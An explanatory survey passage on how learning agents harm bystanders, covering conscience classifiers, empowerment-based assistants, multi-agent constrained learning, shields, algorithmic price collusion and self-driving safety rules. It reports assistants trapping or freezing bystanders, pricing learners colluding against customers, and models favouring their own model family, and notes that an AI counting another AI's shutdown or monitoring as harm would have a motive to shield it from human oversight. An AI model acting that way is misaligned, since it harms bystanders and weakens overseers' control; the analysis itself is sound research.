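Pan and colleagues also built an agent with an "artificial conscience". A classifier, trained on labelled text, predicts whether each available choice is harmful, and the agent subtracts a penalty from the Q value of any choice whose predicted harm is above a threshold. In the same comparison, this agent scored 27.7 points with a disutility of 106. It scored 7 percent fewer points than the ordinary agent and eliminated 92 percent of the harm that the ordinary agent caused beyond random play.

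Unlike the considerate agent, the conscience evaluates a choice before the agent makes it, so during exploration it can discourage a harmful act the first time the agent has the chance to commit it. It relies on labels that people gave to scenes in advance, and random moves can still bypass it. These scores, like the others, describe trained agents.

Mujtaba and colleagues added the judgement only after training, by mixing the trained agent's choices with those of harm classifiers. This works even on an agent that is too expensive to retrain. With equal weights, disutility fell to 102, but points averaged only 15.6 across versions steered against different wrongs. An agent that could read the true labels and used them to minimize wrongdoing had a disutility of 66, so none of the others came close to the least harm possible.

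The disutility score counts a small slight and a massacre as one scene each. The harm score in *TextQuests* (2025), a later benchmark of text games, adds up degrees of harm instead. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests more directly what an agent will give up to avoid harm. In this farm game, a language model drives a tractor with the goal of harvesting corn, and must travel further to go round the animals in its way. The goal doesn't mention the animals, but the score counts how many it runs over.

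### Helping one person at another's expense

A designer who doesn't know what people want could try to preserve their control over what happens to them. Empowerment is a measure of that control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as

E = I(A; S_H | s)

which is the information that a person's actions over the next H steps carry about the state they end up in. If a woman picks at random among four moves that lead to four different places, her one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot blocks two of the moves, so that both leave her where she is, it drops to 1.5 bits. If all four lead to the same place, it is zero, however pleasant the place.

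Earlier researchers had built assistants that maximize the empowerment of a single user. Yang and colleagues put a bystander in the same room. They generated 400 small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, and trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither received any reward for the bystander's situation. The table shows how often each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have:

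| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This happened in ordinary ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed anything there. The goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, probably because its movements made the user's goal harder to infer. The empowerment-maximizing assistants expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

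More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and the choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was powerful. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56 to 31 percent when the assistant could move any box, because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights on 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and there was no obvious way to choose better weights. This method would also be hard to apply to a crowd, since the assistant has to know what each bystander can do.

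Empowerment can also miss harm to a particular person, such as the owner of a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could swap one available option for another, for example by breaking a vase while saving a dish of sushi, and leave total empowerment unchanged.

### Who gets counted

All these methods require someone to decide whom to include in the sum. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the considerate agent as a way to respect many people's values at once, but the agent can do this only for the people in its distribution. If a designer lists the residents of a street but forgets its night cleaners, the cleaners get a caring coefficient of zero.

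Including AI systems on the list is more contentious. Current language models already behave as if other AI agents count for something, even though no one has specified a coefficient for them. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings. In one, a model could give up its places in a queue for shared computers to an agent that otherwise couldn't start work. In another, it could comfort a subagent that had received abusive comments on its code.

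The models' consideration depended on who the other agent was. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged over settings, this gap was as large as 13 percentage points. Within one setting, a single model's rate of considerate behaviour could vary by 75 points depending on the recipient. The other agent's role also seemed to matter. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 together comforted a distressed subagent in 43 percent of cases but supported a distressed peer in only 14 percent.

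Cassel and colleagues measured behaviour and don't claim to know whether concern for the other agent caused it. If it did, that concern would also have a drawback, because an AI system that counts shutdown or monitoring as harm to another AI system has a motive to protect it from human oversight. A designer who wants AI bystanders to count therefore has to specify which of their interests count. Applying one coefficient to everything they might value seems like a mistake.

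### Learning and comparing other people's values

Once the list of agents is settled, the learner still needs a value function for each of them. Alamdari and colleagues suggest watching the environment, running simulations or asking large numbers of people. Klassen and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. But the same action can have different motives. A man who steps into the road whenever a robot approaches may be afraid of it or just polite, and the robot should behave differently in each case.

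Errors in these value estimates lead directly to harm. In the loading bay, a blocked doorway is worth 2 to the caretaker. If the robot wrongly predicts that he can squeeze past and sets the value at 8, ending A scores 16 and ending B scores 15 under the penalty-only form, so the robot blocks the door.

Even a robot that predicted everyone's choices perfectly would not know how to add their values together. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten doesn't change their best choices, so the robot can't tell from their behaviour which scale is right. If it records the caretaker's values at one-tenth the scale, the three endings are worth 0.2, 1 and 1.4 to him, and the robot again blocks his door. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and say that it may be hard to correct by adjusting the caring coefficients.

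A designer could rescale everyone's values so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and best is 1. This stops anyone's large values from dominating the total, but it also makes one resident's late parcel count as much as another's broken hip if those are the worst outcomes each faces. A shared scale set by people, as in the labelled text games, seems more defensible for physical injury than anything a robot could infer from behaviour, but there is no comparably good answer for convenience and annoyance.

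Some designers prefer to give extra weight to whoever is worst off, which means the learner has to track what each person has already received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two people who have received 10 and 2 points. The learner sorts the totals from lowest to highest and multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂. If an action gives the second person another point, total welfare is 3w₁ + 10w₂. When w₁ is larger than w₂, that point adds more to total welfare than a point for the first person would. If the two totals were swapped, the learner should help the first person instead, even if everything around it looked the same.

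The remedy is to add everyone's running total to the state and reward each action by how much it raises welfare, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. On a street with twenty residents, the robot would have to store twenty running totals and identify each person it met to update the right one. This raises the same privacy problem as giving each resident a separate budget.

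## When the other agents are learning too

The considerate agent in the simulated kitchen could rely on the next cook to follow a fixed policy. On a real pavement, another firm's robot may be learning the same street at the same time, so each robot's experiments end up in the other's training data.

### One robot's experiments in another's data

Suppose robots A and B, from different firms, often meet at a narrow gap between a wall and a parked van. B has learned to wait there, so A could drive through, which is worth 2 points more than a detour. But B is still exploring. In 20 percent of meetings it chooses at random between waiting and going, so it goes in 10 percent of them. If both go, they collide and A loses 30 points. Driving through therefore earns A an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2 points, against 0 for the detour, and A learns to take the detour.

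This response to B is right only while B explores. If both firms freeze their policies on the same day, B will always wait at the gap, but A will never come. A robot will keep passing the doors of people at the shopfronts because of experiments that have already ended. More data of the same kind would not have helped A, because its records don't distinguish B's random moves from its deliberate ones.

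B's deliberate behaviour also changes as it learns, partly in response to A, so any fixed model of B goes out of date. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat list two separate obstacles to coordination, the changing policies of other agents ("non-stationarity") and their random actions ("alter-exploration"). Alter-exploration gets worse as the group grows. If 20 robots each explore 5 percent of the time, there is a 62 percent chance at any moment that at least one of a robot's 19 neighbours is acting at random.

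### Experimenting in private

HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, call this problem exploratory action noise. Switching exploration off is no solution, because the agents then keep acting on incomplete knowledge. Reducing it gradually still leaves some random actions in everyone's data. In their alternative, called CLEAN rewards, every agent takes the action that looks best and then privately calculates what would have happened if it alone had done something else:

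C_i = G(a with a_i replaced by a_i′) − G(a)

Here a is the list of everyone's actions, a_i is agent i's own action, a_i′ is the alternative and G is the team's score. If C_i is positive, the alternative would have been better.

They tested this on 1,000 agents that each decide how much to add to a shared total. The team scores best when the total is near a target and badly when it overshoots. Agents with CLEAN rewards came close to the best possible score and scored five times as high as the next best method, difference rewards. That method rewards each agent for how much its own action changed the team's score, but the agents' exploratory actions still affect the rest of the team. A fuller paper, *CLEAN Rewards to Improve Coordination by Removing Exploratory Action Noise* (2014), reports that CLEAN rewards also beat both difference rewards and a plain team score on two test problems.

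Open exploration can badly mislead a large group of learning agents. In one version of the task in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015), each of 1,000 agents picks a whole number from 0 to 14, and the best total is 400. If 100 of them pick at random, their numbers alone add up to about 700, so the other 900 do best by picking 0. A team that learns this perfectly will score zero when exploration stops. The measured effect was milder but went in the same direction. Agents trained with 10 percent random actions later did best when the researchers replaced about 10 percent of them with agents acting at random.

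CLEAN rewards require each agent to know the formula for G, which real agents rarely do. Colby and colleagues had each agent estimate it from its own actions and a broadcast of the team's score. With 15 possible actions per agent, agents using the estimate performed 94 percent as well as those using true CLEAN rewards. With 10 actions, they performed only 75 percent as well, and worse than agents using difference rewards. Random actions do less damage with 10 actions because they add up to about 450, which is already near the best total.

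The second weakness is that agents can all switch actions at once. If 20 of 100 agents each calculate that a different action would be better if the others kept theirs, all 20 may switch and leave the team worse off. For example, robots that each find the same side street empty could all take it and cause a jam.

Private exploration can spare bystanders from random actions, but the calculation protects them only if G includes their interests and correctly predicts the effects on them. An agent that has to estimate G has no data on an action it has never taken, so its first real use of that action is still an experiment on whoever is nearby. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses similar comparisons for another purpose, to reward team members for exploring in ways that complement one another. Its tests measure the team's reward and how much of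 the environment the team covers, so they would not show whether the team disturbed a pedestrian along the way.

### Whose costs the formula counts

A constrained Markov game extends the constrained Markov decision process to several agents acting at once. It has a set of agents N, a shared state s and a joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ), with one part chosen by each agent. In the cooperative version used by Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the team looks for a joint policy π that will

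maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)]

subject to J_i(π) = E[Σ γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d_i for every i in N,

where R is the team's reward, C_i is agent i's cost and d_i is its budget. C_i depends on the whole joint action, so one agent can go over its budget because of what another does.

The phrase "for every i in N" gives a budget to each agent whose actions the joint policy chooses. A pedestrian is not one of these agents, so her injuries count only if a designer includes them in some robot's cost or adds a constraint for her, J_h(π) ≤ d_h, which is mathematically possible even though she has no action in the game. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower formula, in which each agent's constraint depends only on its own state and action. This suits the paper's wireless transmitters,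 which each have a transmission budget, but it can't directly express harm that two robots do together, such as closing in on somebody from both sides.

One person can also suffer a lot of harm when each agent has a separate budget. Suppose ten firms each send 100 robots a day past the same front door, and each firm stays within its limit of 0.1 intrusions per trip on average. The resident may still suffer 100 intrusions a day. To protect her, the designers need one budget for the total, and the firms then have to agree on how much each should hold back.

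*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies this kind of agreement among buildings that share a limited electricity supply. Each building's policy takes as an input the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily use of the shared supply is penalised. Neighbours repeatedly compare their values of λ and move them closer together. Without this exchange, the buildings stayed within the limit only by postponing their demand indefinitely. With it, they stayed within the limit and met their demand, at a cost within 0.2 percent of a central controller's. The method worked with 1,000 agents, but it assumes that no agent's actions change another's state, which rules out robots that can block each other's way.

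### Changing one policy at a time

Gu and colleagues developed multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, or MACPO, for teams whose members do affect one another. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, outline how each round of training works:

1. The team runs its current policies and records the rewards and costs.
2. One agent looks for the change to its own policy that most increases the estimated team reward. The change must keep the estimated cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one.
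3. The next agent does the same, taking the first agent's change into account, and so on through the team.
4. An agent that can't find a change within the budget makes one that reduces the cost instead.

Taking turns prevents the mass switching that can spoil CLEAN rewards. If its assumptions hold, the method limits how far costs can exceed the budget after an update. In practice, the agents estimate costs from samples and use approximations, so they can still exceed the budget during training. The approach also scales poorly. The largest team in Gu and colleagues' tests had eight agents, according to Amaya-Corredor and colleagues.

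### Splitting a shared cost

Often a single number measures the harm a whole team causes. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots pushing a large load towards an obstacle. One of them needs to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, the two that were making progress learn to stop as well, and the load gets stuck.

SafeDiSTL divides the penalty according to influence. It first calculates how strongly a small change in each robot's action would have affected the worst violation in the whole episode. If z_i is the size of that effect for robot i, then with N robots its share of a new cost Δc is

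N · Δc · z_i / (z₁ + … + z_N).

Suppose the load scrapes 3 centimetres deeper into the obstacle than before, and the three effects are 6, 1 and 1. The first robot's penalty is then 6.75 and the other two get 1.125 each, so the three penalties still average 3.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with a team that ignored costs, with MACPO and with a method that uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The table shows how often each team delivered the load without touching an obstacle, after 15 million steps of simulated training.

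| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% |

Splitting the cost helped, but none of these teams would be acceptable near people. With three obstacles, the SafeDiSTL team still touched an obstacle in 83 percent of runs, slightly more often than the team with the ordinary multiplier.

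The results were better in a traffic simulation, where six controllers decided how many cars to let into a city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71 percent as many trips as a team that ignored congestion, and the centre was over capacity for only 0.3 percent as long. MACPO and the multiplier method controlled congestion equally well but completed only 48 and 43 percent as many trips. The constraint counts only cars in the centre, so it does not limit the harm to drivers queueing outside. All these scores are for finished policies and leave out how often the teams broke their limits while learning.

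In SafeDiSTL, a violation adds to the cost only if it is worse than every earlier one in the episode. This rule would be dangerous if applied to pedestrians, because a team that had already knocked one person over could do the same to a second without adding to the cost.

### Shields that rely on promises

A shield for a single robot has to account for anything other agents are physically able to do, which can rule out safe behaviour in a team. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) gives the team its highest reward. If 1 means driving into a narrow gap and 0 means waiting, each robot's separate shield has to stop it from going because the other might go too, so both wait for ever. If the second robot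 commits to always waiting, the first robot's shield can let it through.

Before training, the method searches through sets of such promises, called contracts. It keeps a contract only if the promises together guarantee the team's safety rule, every agent always has a permitted action, and no combination of permitted actions can break a promise. During training, it tries different approved contracts and increasingly uses those that yield the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the safety rule holds throughout learning as long as every agent takes only permitted actions.

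In three of the six test environments, separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In one of these, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The rule requires that the runner always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. The Mars rover also explored only where it could return, but the runner's way back depends on what two other agents do. Without a guarantee that those agents will hold the doors open, a cautious shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways.

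Only 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts passed the software's checks in a simulated convoy of cars, and 390 of 4,097 passed in a food-gathering task. In the environments where ordinary shields worked, the team earned more reward with contracts than with those shields.

The guarantee depends on a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety. It also covers only agents that are party to the contract. Pedestrians and rival firms' robots are not, so the model has to treat anything they might do as possible at any time.

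An ordinary distance rule can contain a similar promise. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained three agents that then kept almost perfect safety records in groups of up to 21. Their braking margin grows with v²/2a, where v is the speed at which two agents approach each other and a is their braking power. For two agents, the rule doubles a because it assumes both will brake. Suppose two robots approach at a combined 3 metres per second and each can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Apart from a small fixed allowance, the rule gives them 0.75 metres to stop. If one robot's brakes fail, they will hit each other at about 2.1 metres per second.

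### When a teammate's sensors are wrong

An attacker can also exploit agents' reliance on their teammates. Zhu and colleagues studied trained teams in which an attacker slightly alters some members' sensor readings. The attacker tries to cause as much harm as possible, even after the unaffected members have done their best to compensate. In several simulated environments, this attack caused more harm than earlier ones but left the team's reward about the same, so an operator who watched only the reward would not notice it.

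The researchers also proved an upper limit on the added harm, though the actual harm may be lower. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the sensor changes and to the square of the number of affected agents, so tampering with twice as many robots quadruples it. The attacker in these tests also knew the whole state of the environment and the team's algorithms, so ordinary sensor faults should do less damage. Even so, teams should be tested with several faulty robots at once, because testing one at a time could miss the worst cases.

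### Exploring among strangers

A robot that can't rely on promises has to predict what other agents will do and allow for errors. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) presents a method for a robot that explores among others that are still learning. The robot sees where the others are and what they do but doesn't know their policies. It assumes that they explore in one of several common ways and estimates from their behaviour how randomly they act.

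One of these ways is the Boltzmann policy, which chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^{Q(a)/T} / Σ e^{Q(b)/T},

where the sum covers all available actions b, and a higher temperature T means more random behaviour. Suppose a neighbour can either move into the robot's path, which the robot thinks is worth 1 point to the neighbour, or stay away, which is worth 2. With T at 1, the neighbour will move into the path with probability 27 percent. But the robot is unsure of these values, and moving in might be worth as much as 2 points. In that case the probability would be 50 percent.

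In the experiments, the robot could take an action only if its cautious estimate of the chance of avoiding a joint accident was at least 70 percent. The action in this example would be ruled out because its cautious estimate is 50 percent, even though its ordinary estimate is 73 percent. If no action met the threshold, the robot took the least risky one.

The researchers put one such rover on a 100-square-metre map of Mars with 19 other learners that explored at random and did not try to avoid collisions. The rover was much safer than an explorer designed to work alone and visited only slightly fewer new places. In a second simulation, two flying robots carried an object together and lost it if they drifted too far apart. The careful robot kept the object safe for longer than a learner that was only penalised for unsafe states, even though its partner acted at random 10 percent of the time.

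A learner that assumed all its neighbours moved completely at random also did poorly, since it ruled out many useful routes unnecessarily. Predicting other learners can therefore make a robot both safer and less overcautious. But the method looks only one step ahead, so it can enter a situation where a collision two steps later is unavoidable. It also assumes that all the agents want the same things, which isn't true of a delivery robot and a woman walking her dog. A 70 percent threshold would be far too low for use near people.

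### Who gives way, and who takes the blame

When two robots cause harm together, the obvious way to assign blame, penalising each for the harm its absence would have prevented, can count the harm twice or miss it entirely. Suppose A and B drive into the gap from opposite ends and trap a pedestrian, causing 10 units of harm. Removing either robot would have prevented all of it, so each gets a penalty of 10, and the penalties add up to twice the harm. Now suppose both robots stop on a dropped kerb that either could have blocked alone. Removing one would not have helped the wheelchair user waiting there, so neither gets a penalty.

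The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids both results. It adds the robots one at a time in every possible order and averages the harm each one adds, so each robot gets half the blame in both cases. That may still seem unfair if A was following its usual route and B was experimenting. SafeDiSTL, which divides blame by influence, measures how much a robot's action mattered but not whether it helped or hurt, so a robot that swerved to avoid the accident could get most of the penalty. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future work include the direction of influence.

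It makes sense for the experimenting robot to give way, because its software records that the next move is a trial, while everyone else expects normal behaviour. The main objection is that other learners will discover that it always yields and push past it every time. Two experimenting robots could also wait for each other forever, so they need a tie-break. A fixed priority order would work, but the lowest-ranked robot would always have to wait.

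Contracts are easier to arrange within a team, where an agent that holds a door open shares in the reward. Between rival firms, a robot that promises to wait delays its own firm's deliveries to speed up the other's. The firms could take turns waiting, or the one that benefits could pay the other.

None of this should reduce the pedestrian's protection. SafeDiSTL uses the divided costs to train each agent, but its multiplier responds to the undivided total. A designer could treat a pedestrian's budget the same way, so that her injury would count in full even if people disagreed about which robot was at fault.

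### Learners that set prices

Companies already use pricing software that reacts to competitors' prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a study of simple reinforcement learners that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to avoid undercutting each other, which was unprofitable. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

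In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. In the 2020 version of the study, profit margins in markets with two competing stations did not change if only one appeared to have adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. This pattern fits programs that learn to avoid competing with each other, although the researchers couldn't tell from the data how each program worked or whether it learned by trial and error.

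Motorists are in much the same position as the pedestrian in a constrained Markov game. The stations choose the prices and earn the profits, and the programs' rewards need not include what drivers pay. But both studies measure the outcome of learning, not the harm from exploration. Nobody paid the trial prices in the simulated market, and the German margins don't separate experimental prices from settled ones. The studies are evidence that learners can adapt to each other in ways that harm outsiders, even if each learner explores harmlessly.

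AI agents that share a resource could have a similar effect. Suppose every user in an office has a separate agent, and each agent reserves as much time as it can on the same computers. Each agent may serve its own user well, but the office could get less done than if one agent had shared out the time. This could happen even if none were exploring.

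## Driving: road tests, simulation and rules of distance

A self-driving car's mistakes can kill people, while a delivery robot's usually cause bruises. Deaths are also so rare per mile that a car can't learn to avoid them from the ones it causes. Developers have therefore moved most of the trial and error into simulators, put human drivers in the car to intervene, or set fixed rules for what the software may do.

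### Too few deaths to learn from

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe. If a car has probability R of completing a mile without a death, the chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To reach a confidence level C, a tester needs

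n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles with no deaths. For the human rate and 95 percent confidence, n is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If people do die, the tester needs far more driving. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to measure those.

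A learner has a harder task than a tester because it must find out which of many ways of driving kills the fewest people. Suppose one policy has the human death rate and a new policy would halve it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a company would have to drive about 4.3 billion miles with each policy, and around 70 people would die in the comparison. A reinforcement learner compares thousands of policies. Each rare death also adds much noise to the learning signal, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of costs.

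In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubt that near misses and interventions by safety drivers are a good substitute for accidents in measuring safety, even though both are much more frequent. A car can go a long way without an intervention if its roads are easy, and near misses are probably a poor guide to accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

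The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, also think driverless cars should aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating that would take roughly 30 billion miles. They argue that if an engineer then changed one line of the planning software, the testing would have to start again, since the change might have introduced a new fault. This argument seems too strict for small repairs, where the earlier miles still provide some evidence of safety. But it is a serious objection to a car that keeps learning in traffic, because each update changes the policy that the earlier miles tested.

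### A formula for the gap

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of rules that limits the commands any planner may give, whether learned or not. The shields described earlier account for everything a person could physically do at speeds up to an assumed maximum. RSS requires the car to prepare only for the worst behaviour it could reasonably expect, an idea that comes from the legal duty of care.

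The basic rule is that a car must not hit the one in front. The rear car has to keep a distance of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a before it responds, and will then brake at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

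Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 3, b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds, and its speed may by then be 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

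| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Rear car will brake at 8 m/s², not 4 | 14 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 48 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 68 m |
| Response time is 1.5 seconds, not 0.5 | 83 m |

The proof that the rule works resembles the one for the shielded robot arm. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap shrinks to d, the car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, so it never reaches the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) put the rule into a form that a computer could check, and its proof confirms that the rule prevents collisions along the lane.

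The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B. With a gap of 43 metres and a front car that brakes at 10 instead of 8, the rear car could hit it at about 23 km/h. A very high B would prevent this, but the rear car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. Regulators should make this decision because a shorter gap saves time for the people in the rear car but puts some of the risk on the people in front.

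### Who has to look out for whom

Under RSS, a car must follow five rules. It must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the detailed version of these rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as combining an obligation not to drive aggressively with permission to drive assertively.

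The permission depends on other people following the rules too. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. If a woman is standing in the road, a car has to be able to stop at least half a metre away from her, the distance she might cover in starting to walk and stopping again. On a fast road with a pavement, the car has priority and doesn't have to allow for anyone running out, including a child hidden behind a parked car. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car isn't responsible for the collision.

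Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second on a road where it has priority, and a six-year-old runs out 8 metres ahead. After half a second's delay the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and it hits the child at about 26 km/h. If it had slowed to 5 metres per second on detecting a child near the kerb, it would have stopped in about 4 metres. RSS doesn't require the car to slow down, because the child's dash counts as unreasonable behaviour. But six-year-olds do behave unreasonably, and so do people who are drunk or confused. The argument for the rule, that a car that prepared for everything could hardly move, is convincing on a motorway but much less so outside a school, where slowing down delays the passengers by a few seconds.

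Some crashes have victims but nobody who is clearly responsible. Suppose two cars, one behind the other, are approaching a broken-down van. The first swerves at the last moment, and the second, whose driver couldn't see the van, runs into it. The second driver was entitled to assume that the first was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The first driver wasn't, but didn't hit anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in a case like this.

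The distances for pedestrians also need checking before anyone writes them into law. For someone running at 10 km/h, the 2017 paper gives a danger zone of roughly 15 metres, but its own assumptions about reaction time and braking seem to imply about 5 metres.

### Testing a driver to see how she reacts

Human drivers sometimes edge towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there will let them in. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) made a simulated self-driving car do the same. This is a clear case of exploration aimed at another person, because the car acts partly to see how the other driver will respond.

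The car wants to know whether the driver beside it is attentive or distracted. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a belief b, such as a 50 percent chance that she is attentive.
2. For each manoeuvre it might make, it predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted one would respond. The model of a distracted driver gives less weight to avoiding collisions.
3. It picks the manoeuvre with the highest expected value of H(b) − H(b′) + λr, where H measures uncertainty, b′ is the belief after seeing her reaction, r is the ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and λ is a weight.
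4. It carries out the start of the manoeuvre, watches her, updates its belief and plans again.

Suppose an attentive driver brakes in response to a nudge 90 percent of the time and a distracted one 20 percent of the time. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises from 50 to 82 percent. If she doesn't, it falls to 11 percent. On average, the nudge cuts the car's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.6. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on and the car learns nothing.

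Sadigh and colleagues tried this on eight people aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional driving simulator. The participants drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. The car either just watched them or tested them by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. Averaged over both methods, the car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Testing was significantly more accurate than watching. When the car inferred that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even reversed to make room.

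The study is small, and nobody in a simulator can get hurt. More worryingly, the test is most dangerous for the drivers it is meant to identify. The car detects that a driver is looking at her phone by braking in front of her while she does so. The only protection is the collision term in r, which works like a fixed penalty, so the information expected from a manoeuvre could outweigh it.

RSS would not settle the matter either, because it allows a front car to brake as hard as B and holds the driver behind responsible if she was following too closely. She could therefore be blamed for a crash that began as a test of her attention, although the fifth duty would at least require the car to stop braking if that would prevent the crash. A better rule for such tests would allow only manoeuvres that remain safe even if the other driver doesn't react. The car could still learn something from an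 attentive driver's small adjustments.

A good argument for some probing is that a car that knows a nearby driver is distracted can keep away from her, which is in her interest too. But Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people accept being probed, which is a question of consent as well as comfort, and they note that a defensive driver might respond by becoming more aggressive. A follow-up, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), reports better results than passive learning in simulated traffic. It also assumes that the driver's character doesn't change, so it can't measure whether repeated probing makes people drive worse.

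### Learning on a real road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues let a car learn by trial and error outside a simulator. The two-seater electric car had one forward-facing camera and a safety driver, and it earned more reward the further it travelled before the driver took over. Its learning method explored by adding random noise to the car's controls.

Each attempt ended when the safety driver intervened or the speed passed 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane for another attempt. The car learned to follow the lane along a 250-metre stretch of road in a handful of attempts. This was historically important because it showed that a car could learn something useful from very little real driving.

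The low speed and the driver's attention protected other people. If the driver takes a second to react, the car travels less than 3 metres in that time at 10 km/h, but 28 metres at 100 km/h. The car also only had to stay in a lane, not deal with traffic. A reward based on interventions reflects only what alarmed the safety driver, so it misses a cyclist who braked because of a wobble that the driver thought was harmless.

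### A billion kilometres in a simulator

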